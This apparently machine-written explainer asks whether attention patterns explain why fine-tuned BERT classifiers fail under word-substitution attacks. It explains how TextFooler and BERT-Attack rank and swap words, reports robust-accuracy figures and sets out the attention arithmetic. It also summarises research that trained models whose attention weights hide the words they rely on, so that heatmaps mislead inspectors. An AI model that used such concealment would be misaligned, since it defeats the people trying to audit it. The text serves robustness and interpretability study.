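# Do attention patterns explain why transformer text classifiers are brittle?

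## Text classifiers, small input changes and three explanations of failure

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. It might label a film review as positive or negative, a news item as belonging to one of four topics, or an article as genuine or fake. In a related task, natural language inference, the program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Since 2018, a common way to build such programs has been to take BERT, a neural network that Google researchers had trained on books and Wikipedia, and train it a little further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

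The resulting classifiers do well on ordinary test data, but small edits can make them fail. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) quotes part of a film review that highly recommends the film. The classifier labelled it positive, then switched to negative when "highly" was changed to "inordinately". The new adverb is clumsy, but few readers would think the review was negative.

One explanation for such failures is that the classifier relies too heavily on a few relationships between words, and that these relationships appear in its attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table of numbers that sets how much each word's representation draws on the representations of the other words.

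### From a sentence to a label

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words for common words and pieces of words for rare ones. Its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). BERT adds a special token, [CLS], which doesn't represent any word, to the start of every input. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions. This vector is the sum of three others, which represent the token itself, its position, and which sentence of a pair it belongs to.

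The vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms every token's vector separately. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this design, the transformer, and wrote the attention step as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

An attention head is one copy of this computation. From each token's current vector it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three matrices learned in training. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked up, one row per token. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token in the text, i included, and divides each result by √d, where d is the length of a key (64 in BERT-base). The softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention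 weights, and the head's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. For a single token:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)  and  zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

For a text of three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head's attention pattern for a text is the full table of its weights aᵢⱼ.

Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from giving nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, unscaled scores of 8 or −8 would not be unusual, and a gap of 8 between two scores gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other.

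BERT-base runs 12 heads in parallel in each layer, 144 in all, each with its own matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs, passes them through one more matrix and adds the result to the token's old vector.

After the last layer, the classifier uses only C, the final vector of the [CLS] token. It multiplies C by a matrix W with one row per label, and softmax(CWᵀ) gives a probability for each label. Fine-tuning adds only W, but it also adjusts all 110 million parameters of BERT-base, including the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so a regularity in the labelled examples can change the attention patterns too.

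In this layout, the [CLS] token starts with the same vector whatever the text, and the feed-forward networks move no information between positions. Everything that distinguishes a positive review from a negative one therefore reaches [CLS] through attention outputs. When a swapped word changes the label, some attention output must also have changed, so finding such a change does not show what caused the new label.

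### Edited sentences and shifted test sets

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) sorts textual attacks by the size of the unit they alter. Character-level changes are misspellings, which a spell checker can often undo. Sentence-level changes are paraphrases, which according to Bouri and Saoud typically fail to keep the original meaning. Word-level changes are the most widely used, and mostly swap a word for a near-synonym. Attacks can also insert or delete words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) added deletion to an attack that had previously only substituted words.

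Robustness to synonym swaps can be defined exactly. Let S(w) be the k words nearest to w, within a set distance, in a space where words used in similar ways lie close together. Each permitted version of a sentence keeps each word w or replaces it with a member of S(w). A classifier is robust on that sentence if it labels every permitted version correctly. This is a demanding standard, because a 20-word review with eight substitutes per word has 9²⁰ versions, more than 10¹⁹. Nobody can check them all, so an attack searches them for one that the classifier mislabels.

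Closeness in such a space is only a rough indication that two words mean the same thing. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, found attacks that replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities and "Wednesday" with "Thursday". Both swaps change what a news item reports, though neither should change its topic.

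Distribution shift can be tested without editing any sentences, by using test texts from a different population than the training texts. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) writes this as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the text and Y is the label. The paper describes inference models that tend to predict "contradiction" whenever a negation word such as "never" or "no" appears. A test set in which sentences with "no" carried all three labels equally often would expose that rule. The score on such a set is an average over its sentences, whereas an attack starts from a sentence that the classifier gets right and searches for a similar one that it gets wrong.

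Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Du and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to shortcuts learned from the data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) proposes unifying the two, since the edited sentences can count as samples from a distribution slightly shifted from the original. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) instead groups attacks with purpose-built test sets as synthetic shifts, and separates these from natural shifts such as the move from general to medical text.

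Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, found that more training data improved both accuracy on unfamiliar domains and robustness to attack, which is some evidence that the two go together. But for image classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against synthetic perturbations brought little or no consistent gain on natural shifts. Text may differ from images, but this result is reason enough not to substitute one kind of test for the other. The "inordinately" example also supports keeping the tests separate, because "highly" before "recommend" is good evidence that a reviewer liked a film, and so the label can flip even when the classifier isn't relying on a shortcut.

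### How an attack finds the words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. TextFooler and BERT-Attack follow the same plan. Both send texts to the classifier and record the scores it returns, so neither needs to see inside it.

The attack begins by ranking the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, while BERT-Attack puts a mask token in its place, and both record how far the score of the correct label drops. In BERT-Attack's notation the importance of word w in sentence S is

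I(w) = o(S) − o(S without w)

where o is the classifier's raw score for the correct label. TextFooler adds a further term when deleting the word is enough to flip the label: the rise in the score of the new label.

Both attacks then replace words, starting with the most important one. TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms, then drops those that are a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. BERT-Attack gets its candidates from a second copy of BERT, without fine-tuning, which proposes words that fit the context. It leaves the original word in place rather than masking it, because with "cat" masked in "I like the cat", the model might just as well propose "dog". For sentiment tasks, it also has to filter out antonyms, which BERT does not distinguish from synonyms.

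Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 chance of being positive (the numbers here are invented). Deleting "recommend" lowers that to 0.60 and deleting "highly" lowers it to 0.70, while deleting other words barely changes it. The attack therefore tries substitutes for "recommend" first. None flips the label, so it keeps the one that lowers the score most, say "suggest", at 0.75. It then moves on to "highly", finds a substitute that takes the score below 0.5, and stops. If the attack runs out of words to replace before the label flips, it fails on that review.

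Much of the effect of these attacks comes from ranking words by importance. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews and changed 16.7% of the words. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% when they picked the words at random, and to 11.5% when they followed the ranking. The label therefore depends heavily on a few words in each review, as one would expect if the attention explanation were right. But the importance score measures only how single words affect the output, not relationships between words or attention. Changing words ranked as unimportant can evidently cause errors too. When Li and colleagues reversed the ranking on an inference set, so that the least important words were changed first, accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, although the attack had to change 15.0% of the words instead of 8.8%.

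TextFooler also never replaces stop words, which are common function words such as "the" and "none", because replacing them breaks the grammar. The word-level shortcuts that Du and colleagues describe consist mainly of stop words, numbers and negations. A classifier could therefore rely on some of the best-known shortcuts, and TextFooler would not replace the words it relies on.

### How far accuracy falls

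Studies of these attacks commonly report three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1%, a success rate of (95.6 − 5.1)/95.6, or about 95%. Robust accuracy can overstate how robust a classifier is, because a failed attack may not have tried an edit that would have caused an error.

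Li and colleagues (2020) reported that their attack reduced average accuracy to under 10% while changing under 10% of the words. That average accuracy includes natural language inference. On the four text-classification sets alone, it was about 10.7%, and on AG's News, a set of short news items, the attack had to change 15.4% of the words. The percentages of words changed partly reflect text length. They work out to roughly six to ten words per text on all four sets, whether the text is a 43-word news item or an 885-word article. Plain BERT remained easy to break in tests from 2025 and 2026. Fazla and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 99% across a group of classifiers that included BERT, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, reported that its robust accuracy was 3.5% to 10.9%.

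Some flips are not the classifier's mistake. When Li and colleagues gave human judges a mix of original and edited texts, the judges' accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on film reviews, but from 90% to 70% on inference pairs, where changing one word can change the right answer. Bad edits therefore don't explain most of the collapse in the classifier's accuracy on film reviews, though they may explain more of it on inference pairs.

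Robust accuracy also depends on the attack and the dataset, and a figure means little unless both are named. Singh and colleagues ran three attacks on a BERT classifier for short film reviews that had a clean accuracy of 84.2%. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% under the weakest attack and to 19.5% under their own, a genetic algorithm that combines edited texts to produce new ones and changes more words than the other two attacks. On AG's News, BERT's accuracy was 73.2% under the same algorithm and 10.6% under BERT-Attack.

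### What the attention explanation could mean

The claim that attention explains brittleness can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

Attention may transmit a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A standard example is the link between negation words and the label "contradiction" in natural language inference data. Fine-tuning would change the query and key matrices until [CLS] took a large share of its update from any "not", and the value matrices until that share favoured "contradiction". The classifier would then be using a shortcut, and an edit to the "not" could change the predicted label.

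The underlying cause is the data, which is compatible with the carrier version. The data shapes the model during training, while the attention pattern acts when the model runs. After training, the label depends only on the text and the learned parameters, so whatever the correlation left behind has to operate through those. Balancing the data before training could have kept the shortcut from forming, and switching off the right heads afterwards might keep that same shortcut from operating.

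Attention may instead be a separate source of brittleness that would remain even with flawless data. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to a fixed total, so one new word can change the weight on all the others. Bouri and colleagues take a similar view. They compute an upper bound on how fast each number in a layer's attention output can change as the input changes, and train the model to keep those bounds low. However, a bound only limits what could happen, so a high bound does not show how many label flips unstable attention actually causes.

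The remaining possibility is that attention patterns change along with the label but do not cause the change. This can only apply to attention weights, because some attention output must change whenever the label does. For example, "inordinately" may have appeared mostly in complaints in BERT's training data. Its value vector could then add negative sentiment to [CLS] even if replacing "highly" with "inordinately" left every attention weight unchanged.

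The three explanations predict different results when we intervene on the model. In the table, "ablation" means switching off part of the model to see what depends on it.

| Version | After removing the correlation from the training data | After ablating heads | In a model without self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Reliance on the shortcut falls, and so do the failures it caused | Ablating the heads that carry the shortcut has a similar effect, without retraining | Failures persist, because the model learns the same correlation by other means |
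| Separate source | Brittleness stays much the same | Robust accuracy rises when the most sensitive heads go | Brittleness falls, given equal data and clean accuracy |
| By-product | Brittleness falls only if the correlation was behind it, whatever the attention weights do | No selective gain: the flips remain, or clean accuracy suffers too | Brittleness stays much the same |

Each of these tests has limitations. A model without self-attention usually also differs from BERT in size and pretraining, so TextFooler's success against convolutional and recurrent classifiers is evidence against the separate-source version but doesn't refute it. Comparing architectures also can't show whether attention is a carrier or a by-product. Ablation can, if accuracy holds up on texts where the shortcut doesn't help, because a head that carries a shortcut may also have legitimate uses. If a correlation is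 removed from the data, the classifier needs to be tested under distribution shift as well as attacked, because the attacks skip many shortcut words. More than one version may also be true of the same classifier, which may change its prediction on one review because of a shortcut and on another because its attention is unstable.

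## How a changed word reaches the label through self-attention

Swapping one word for another can change a head's output in two ways. The head may take a different share from each token, or a token may supply something different at the same share. For the [CLS] token, the head's output is

z = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Suppose a new word changes each attention weight aⱼ by Δaⱼ and each value vector vⱼ by Δvⱼ. The output then changes by

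Δz = Σⱼ Δaⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼΔvⱼ + Σⱼ ΔaⱼΔvⱼ

The first sum is the weight change, which applies the difference in weights to the old value vectors. The second is the content change, which applies the old weights to the difference in value vectors. The third is the interaction, which involves only tokens whose weight and value vector both changed.

In the first layer, the query q of [CLS] is the same for every text. If the new word takes up as many tokens as the old one, only the replaced token gets a new key and value. If Δx is the difference between the two words' vectors, and W_K and W_V are the head's key and value matrices, the token's score changes by q·(W_KΔx)/√d and its value vector by W_VΔx. Two synonyms can therefore have nearly the same key in a given head but very different values, or the reverse. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes a similar point about replacing a token's whole vector: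 to first order, the attention on that token changes only through the part of the difference that enters the head's score.

How far the weights move depends on where they start. If sₖ is the score of token k, the derivative of the softmax is

∂aⱼ/∂sₖ = aⱼ(δⱼₖ − aₖ)

where δⱼₖ is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise. As token k's score rises, its own weight grows at the rate aₖ(1 − aₖ), and every other token's weight shrinks at the rate aⱼaₖ, which keeps the total at 1. Multiplying by the value vectors and adding up gives the effect on the output:

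∂z/∂sₖ = aₖ(vₖ − z)

Changing a token's attention score affects the head's output most when the token already has substantial attention weight and its value vector is far from that output. If only the value vector vₖ changes, the output moves by the attention weight aₖ times that change.

Bouri and colleagues get the same two parts, one from changed attention weights and one from changed content, when they differentiate a full attention layer. Their Attention Sensitivity Tensor bounds the two parts together, so a smaller bound could mean steadier weights, weaker content effects or both. The derivative has no interaction term because the product of two tiny changes is negligible. But a word swap can be a large change, and then the interaction is no longer negligible.

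### A flip that needs both changes

Suppose we replace each value vector with a single number, its contribution to the label, where a positive number counts towards "positive" and a negative number towards "negative". This ignores everything between the head and the label. [CLS] attends to three tokens with scores 0, 2 and 0 and contributions −1, 3 and −1. The attention weights are about 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107, and the output is 0.787 × 3 − 0.213, or about 2.15, so the classifier labels the text positive.

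An attack replaces the middle word with a synonym that has a score of 1 and a contribution of 0.5. The weights become about 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The table gives the output for each combination of old and new weights and contributions.

| | Original contribution (3) | New contribution (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.15 | 0.18 |
| New weights | 1.30 | −0.14 |

Neither change flips the label alone, but together they do. The weight change lowers the output by 0.84 and the content change lowers it by 1.97. If these effects were additive, the output would fall to −0.66. It falls only to −0.14 because the interaction between the changes raises it by 0.53. The content change makes the middle token less positive, so reducing that token's weight lowers the output by less.

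The share of the flip due to attention weights therefore depends on the order in which the changes are made. Changing the weights lowers the output by 0.84 if done first, but by only 0.32 if the content has already changed. Someone comparing the two attention patterns would see the middle token's weight fall from 0.79 to 0.58 and might well blame that for the new label, although this shift alone leaves the output clearly positive.

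### Concentrated attention and unstable attention

The rate aₖ(1 − aₖ) is highest, at 0.25, when a token has half the weight, and it approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1. A one-point fall in a token's score lowers a weight of 0.5 to 0.27, but lowers a weight of 0.99 only to about 0.97. If the middle token in the example had started with a weight of 0.99, that fall would lower the output only from 2.96 to 2.89. Changing the token's contribution from 3 to 0.5 instead would lower the output to 0.49.

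When one token holds nearly all the attention weight, small changes in score barely alter the weights, but the head's output depends almost entirely on that token's content. Concentrated attention and unstable attention are therefore different faults. The common criticism that a classifier relies on a few token relationships describes concentration, while the idea that softmax is a separate source of brittleness depends on instability. Fixing one may worsen the other. For example, training a head to spread its attention so that its top token's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.5 would roughly halve the effect of that token's content but make its weight about 25 times as sensitive to small changes in score.

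A concentrated attention pattern is stable only under modest changes in score. If the other two tokens score 0, the middle token needs a score of about 5.3 to get 0.99 of the weight. A substitute that also scored 0 would get only a third.

### From one head to the final label

The output of a head still has to get through the rest of the network. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the next step as

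y = LN(x + Σₕ W_Oʰzʰ + b)

Here x is the token's old vector, zʰ is the output of head h, W_Oʰ is head h's part of the output matrix, and b is a constant vector. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the result to a standard spread. Adding x back is called a residual connection.

The residual connection can dilute a change. If the heads add little compared with x, even a large relative change in one head's output hardly alters the sum. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier findings that attention has a fairly small influence in BERT compared with the residual connection. But the residual connection also preserves changes. A change added to the [CLS] vector in layer 3 is still part of the sum in layer 4, and the swapped token keeps its altered vector, which heads in every later layer can attend to again. Small changes can build up this way over 12 layers.

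Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the whole sum, so changing one contribution rescales all the others. If a substitute word reduces that spread, the contributions of the unchanged words grow.

The feed-forward network comes next. In the original transformer, it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, and BERT replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a smooth curve. The cut-off can cancel a change or let it through. If a unit's input rises from −3 to −1, its output is zero both times. If the input rises from −0.5 to 1.5, the output rises from zero to 1.5, and W₂ may then enlarge that change or offset it with changes in other units.

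From the second layer on, the keys and values of all the other tokens can change, and so can the query of [CLS], because the first layer has mixed the new word into them. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, show how much a word's vector can depend on its neighbours. They found a direction in the vectors of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word, that separates positive words from negative ones. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the negated word switched sides along this direction between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction.

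Tigges and colleagues also found that language models collect sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. When they removed the sentiment direction at commas alone, a model labelling film reviews lost 36% of its above-chance accuracy. If BERT does something similar, [CLS] could pick up the effect of a swapped adjective from a comma. A low attention weight on the swapped word in the last layer would then not mean that the word had little influence.

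### Which layers text changes affect most

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers of a fine-tuned BERT-base that are most affected when the input changes. They edited the test texts in eight ways: dropping nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word; swapping words; adding irrelevant words; changing characters; and switching the gender of words. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the label from that layer's [CLS] vector, then compared its performance on clean and edited texts. They listed the three layers where performance dropped most.

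BERT's first and last layers were generally affected more than its middle layers, although the paper's discussion stresses only the later layers. Added words mostly affected the lower layers. In GPT-2, the early layers also showed large effects.

These results show where damage is visible, but it may begin elsewhere. The last layer receives every change from the layers below it, so it could lose a lot of accuracy without introducing any errors itself. The method also doesn't separate changes in attention weights from changes in content. None of the edits came from a search for harmful synonyms. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, BERT kept at least 92% of its accuracy under every edit except changed characters, where it kept 84%. TextFooler and BERT-Attack do far more damage, and may do it in other layers.

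### Holding the attention weights fixed

A more direct test is to change the words while holding the attention weights fixed. This would help explain an example in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025). A classifier correctly labelled the comment "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but labelled it non-toxic after an attack replaced "observations" with "terms", even though the insult remained. [CLS] may have attended less to "imbeciles", which would be a weight change. Alternatively, the vector for "imbeciles" may have changed after mixing with the vector for "terms", or "terms" may itself have pushed the classifier towards "non-toxic". Both of these would be content changes.

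The test takes two extra runs. One processes the altered sentence but replaces the attention patterns of all 144 heads with those saved from the original sentence, so the new word can affect the label only through the value vectors, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks. The other processes the original sentence with the patterns from the altered one. As *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, freezing the attention weights separates every path through them from the paths through the values.

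If the label flips even with the original attention weights in place, the content change was enough, and if it flips in the reverse run, the weight change was enough. Sometimes either change is enough alone, and sometimes, as in the worked example, the flip needs both. Repeating this over a few hundred successful attacks would show how many flips depend on the weights changing. It would not show how many depend on concentrated attention, because a head that always puts most of its weight on "not" passes on any change to that token even when its attention pattern is frozen. The test is therefore mainly useful for studying unstable attention.

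Each path also includes more effects in a whole network than in a single head. In the reverse run, new attention weights in layer 1 produce new vectors in layer 2, and the test counts these vectors as part of the weight path. Freezing one layer or head at a time would show where the important weight changes happen.

Attention patterns are also hard to transfer between texts of different lengths. *Reversed Attention* (2024) inserted attention patterns into GPT models and used only examples with the same length and format, so that the attention tables would match in size. In BERT, a one-token word may have a three-token substitute. Leaving out such swaps would make the test easier to run but would skew it towards common substitutes.

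The choice of measure also matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied the wider family of methods that copy internal values from one run into another. They found that changing the metric or the way the input is altered could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. In the worked example, a count of label flips would show no effect from content alone, though the output fell from 2.15 to 0.18, so a fair test would report both label flips and the change in output.

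### What the nearest experiments found

A brief literature search found no experiment that ran this test on a fine-tuned BERT-style classifier under attack. The closest work on such classifiers switches off whole attention heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked BERT classifiers trained on Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. They kept only the texts on which the attack had succeeded, so accuracy started near zero. Setting one head's output to zero raised accuracy by 50.5 points on Jigsaw and 23.6 points on ToxiGen, and the same head had the largest effect on both.

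Setting a head's output to zero removes both its weights and its content, so these gains don't show which one the attack exploited. The Jigsaw figure may also be largely due to the mix of labels. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked were toxic, so at least 88% of the 5,026 successful attacks made a harmless comment look toxic. The paper describes the vulnerable heads as detectors for the toxic class. Switching one off would push most predictions back towards "non-toxic", which is correct for most of these comments, whatever the attack had done to the attention pattern. On unaltered comments, with equal numbers of each label, switching off this head lowered BERT's accuracy by 5 points.

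Other experiments replace vectors and let the attention weights change in response. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of film-review phrases with the same number of tokens and swapped only the part of their vectors along a sentiment direction, in one layer of the language model Pythia. This flipped 53.5% of the outputs when the direction had been trained to change the output. Directions found by four simpler methods flipped 12% to 17%, and a random direction flipped 0.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* offers one possible reason for the gap: swapping along a trained direction can raise the attention on a token even where replacing the token's whole vector would not change it. Some of the 53.5% could therefore come from changes in attention weights that no real word swap would cause.

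Only one of these studies held attention fixed in both directions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave GPT-2 sentences to continue, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The ending "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The researchers measured how the ratio of the two endings' probabilities changed when "she" became "he". The ratio rose by an average of 25% in GPT-2 small and 105% in the largest version. These averages exclude sentences with negative or very small effects.

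Vig and colleagues then made the same swap but kept the attention weights from the original sentence. Afterwards, they kept the original word and inserted the weights from the altered sentence. Changing only the weights had the larger effect in all but the smallest of the five model sizes. In GPT-2 small, changing the weights of 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and many of the others reduced the effect.

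The effects of the two paths added up to roughly the total effect, unlike in the worked example, possibly because of how the sentences were designed. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a pronoun at the end can change the attention weights on "nurse" and "farmer" but not their vectors. This limits how much the two paths can interact. In a BERT classifier, [CLS] usually attends to the swapped word itself, whose key and value change together. The pronoun task may also favour the weight path, since deciding whom "she" refers to depends largely on attending to the right noun.

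Vig and colleagues also tested BERT, as a model that fills in blanks rather than as a classifier, and the results depended on how they scored the endings. In BERT-large, a few heads seemed to dominate under one scoring method but not under another. *What Changed?* (2022) compared GPT-2 models before and after training meant to reduce gender bias, and found that the most influential heads were in different layers in different models. Fine-tuning BERT on film reviews may likewise change how the effect of a swapped word is split among its heads.

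## Finding which token relationships a classifier relies on

An attention head can give most of its attention to a token that has no effect on the label. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value for the label is 0, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value is 5. The head's output is 0.5, all from the second token, so cutting the connection to the first token changes nothing.

If every token had the same value vector v, the attention weights would not affect a head's output, because the weights add up to 1 and Σⱼ aⱼv would always equal v. Value vectors in BERT are not identical, but layers of mixing can give many tokens much of the same information, and shifting weight among those tokens then changes the head's output little. A large attention weight is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on that connection. Removing or altering the connection and measuring how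 much the prediction changes gives better evidence.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many researchers once took attention weights to show which words led to a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTMs with a single attention layer on top. A BiLSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions.

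For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was based on how much the prediction changed when each word was deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

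On short film-review sentences, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4, meaning they ranked roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was 0.08 for one label and 0.13 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low agreement, because its attention weights apply to vectors that already mix information from many words, while a heatmap shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

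The second test kept the word vectors and changed only the weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights singled out "waste", but the model's output was still 0.01 with weights that singled out "was" instead. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are nearly decisive and changing the attention did change the prediction.

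Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, but a trained model computes its weights from the text, so there may be no actual model that produces the weights they found. Many sets of weights will also give the same result, because the model combines the vectors of all the tokens into a single score, and an average review in IMDb, a set of long film reviews, has 179 tokens. Finding another set that works therefore doesn't show that the original explanation is false.

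In their own version of the test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was harder than searching for different attention weights one text at a time, but on IMDb one such model matched the original's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, although its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. They then gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. It scored 0.863 on IMDb with equal weights on all words, 0.905 with the original model's weights, and 0.700 with weights from an adversarially trained model. The original model had evidently given more weight to informative words.

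That is a point in attention's favour, but the simple network was trained to use those weights, so its score doesn't show how far the original model relied on the same words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found tasks where learned attention weights hardly improved the score. On the hockey and baseball posts, a BiLSTM scored 0.934 with equal weights on every word and 0.942 with learned weights. The weakest correlation in Jain and Wallace's results comes from this same task.

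The weak correlation could also mean that the other measures are at fault. *Order in the Court* (2021) surveyed a wider range of explanation methods, including attention, and found that they tended to disagree with one another. Jain and Wallace did not call gradients the ground truth, but they pointed out that gradients and word deletion usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

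In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted those effects better than ranking them by size.

### Low weights on decisive words, high weights on empty ones

A classifier can also rely on words that get almost no attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to behave this way by adding a penalty to the training objective:

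R = −λ log(1 − Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ)

Here mⱼ is 1 for words the model should appear to ignore and 0 for all others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R is close to zero when the marked words get little attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1. In BERT, Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention from [CLS] to the marked words. They also blocked attention between the marked words and the rest of the text, so unmarked words could not pick up information from them and pass it on.

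One task attached a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and marked every word of the review. With the review deleted, BERT's accuracy was 50.4%, about chance. With the review present and no penalty on attention to the marked words, accuracy was 90.8%, and the head that attended most to the review gave it 96.2% of its attention. Training with the penalty cut that share to below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 90.2%. Since the Wikipedia sentence is unrelated to the review's sentiment, the classifier must still have been using the review.

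Simpler models avoided the penalty in at least two ways. In models where words could not exchange information before the attention layer, training made the vectors of the marked words longer, which offset their small attention weights. For example, a weight of 0.001 on a contribution of 3,000 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a contribution of 3. In a BiLSTM that identified gender from pronouns, the information moved to neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still classified more than 99% of cases correctly.

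They also showed three graduate students the attention weights of an ordinary model and a manipulated one, both of which labelled people as physicians or surgeons. The students judged from the weights that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models used gender to reach about 96% accuracy.

These results show that a low attention weight doesn't prove a word had no influence on the prediction. But ordinary fine-tuning includes no such penalty, so attention weights in standard BERT classifiers may not be misleading in this way.

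In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) built a classifier for IMDb reviews and added four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The classifier could attend only to these tokens and the first five tokens of the review. The default tokens contain no information about the film, but the model computed its attention from the whole review, so which token it attended to could still carry information about the review.

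With an encoder that only summed the weighted vectors, the default tokens received 68.3% of the attention on positive reviews and 93.5% on negative ones. Nearly all of this went to "A" on positive reviews and to the other three letters on negative ones, so the attention layer was in effect classifying the reviews and encoding the label in which letters it weighted. Bai and colleagues suggest that the letters' fixed vectors helped, since "A" was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad" and the other letters were slightly closer to "bad". With a more complex encoder, the default tokens received 85.2% on negative reviews but only 17.0% on positive ones, so the paper's statement that they received more than half of the attention isn't true in every case.

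None of these models was a transformer, and the figures come from the training set. The design also left few useful words to attend to, because the first five tokens of a long review seldom give a verdict. Still, the experiment shows a kind of reliance that a heatmap would misrepresent. The prediction depends on which token gets the attention, but that token's meaning hardly matters. An edit elsewhere in the review could flip the label by moving the attention from "A" to "B".

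### Measuring what each connection contributes

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, combined attention weights with gradients to estimate how much each connection in a fine-tuned BERT contributes to a prediction. They treat the attention weights of one layer as an input that can be turned up or down while the text stays the same. Call these weights A, and let F(A) be the model's output for the label in question. The calculation has three steps:

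1. Multiply all the layer's attention weights by a number α and raise α from 0, where no token attends to any other, to 1, where the weights have their actual values.
2. At each value of α, compute the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, and integrate these gradients over α.
3. Multiply each integral by the actual attention weight.

For head h, the result is a table with one score for each pair of tokens:

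Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα

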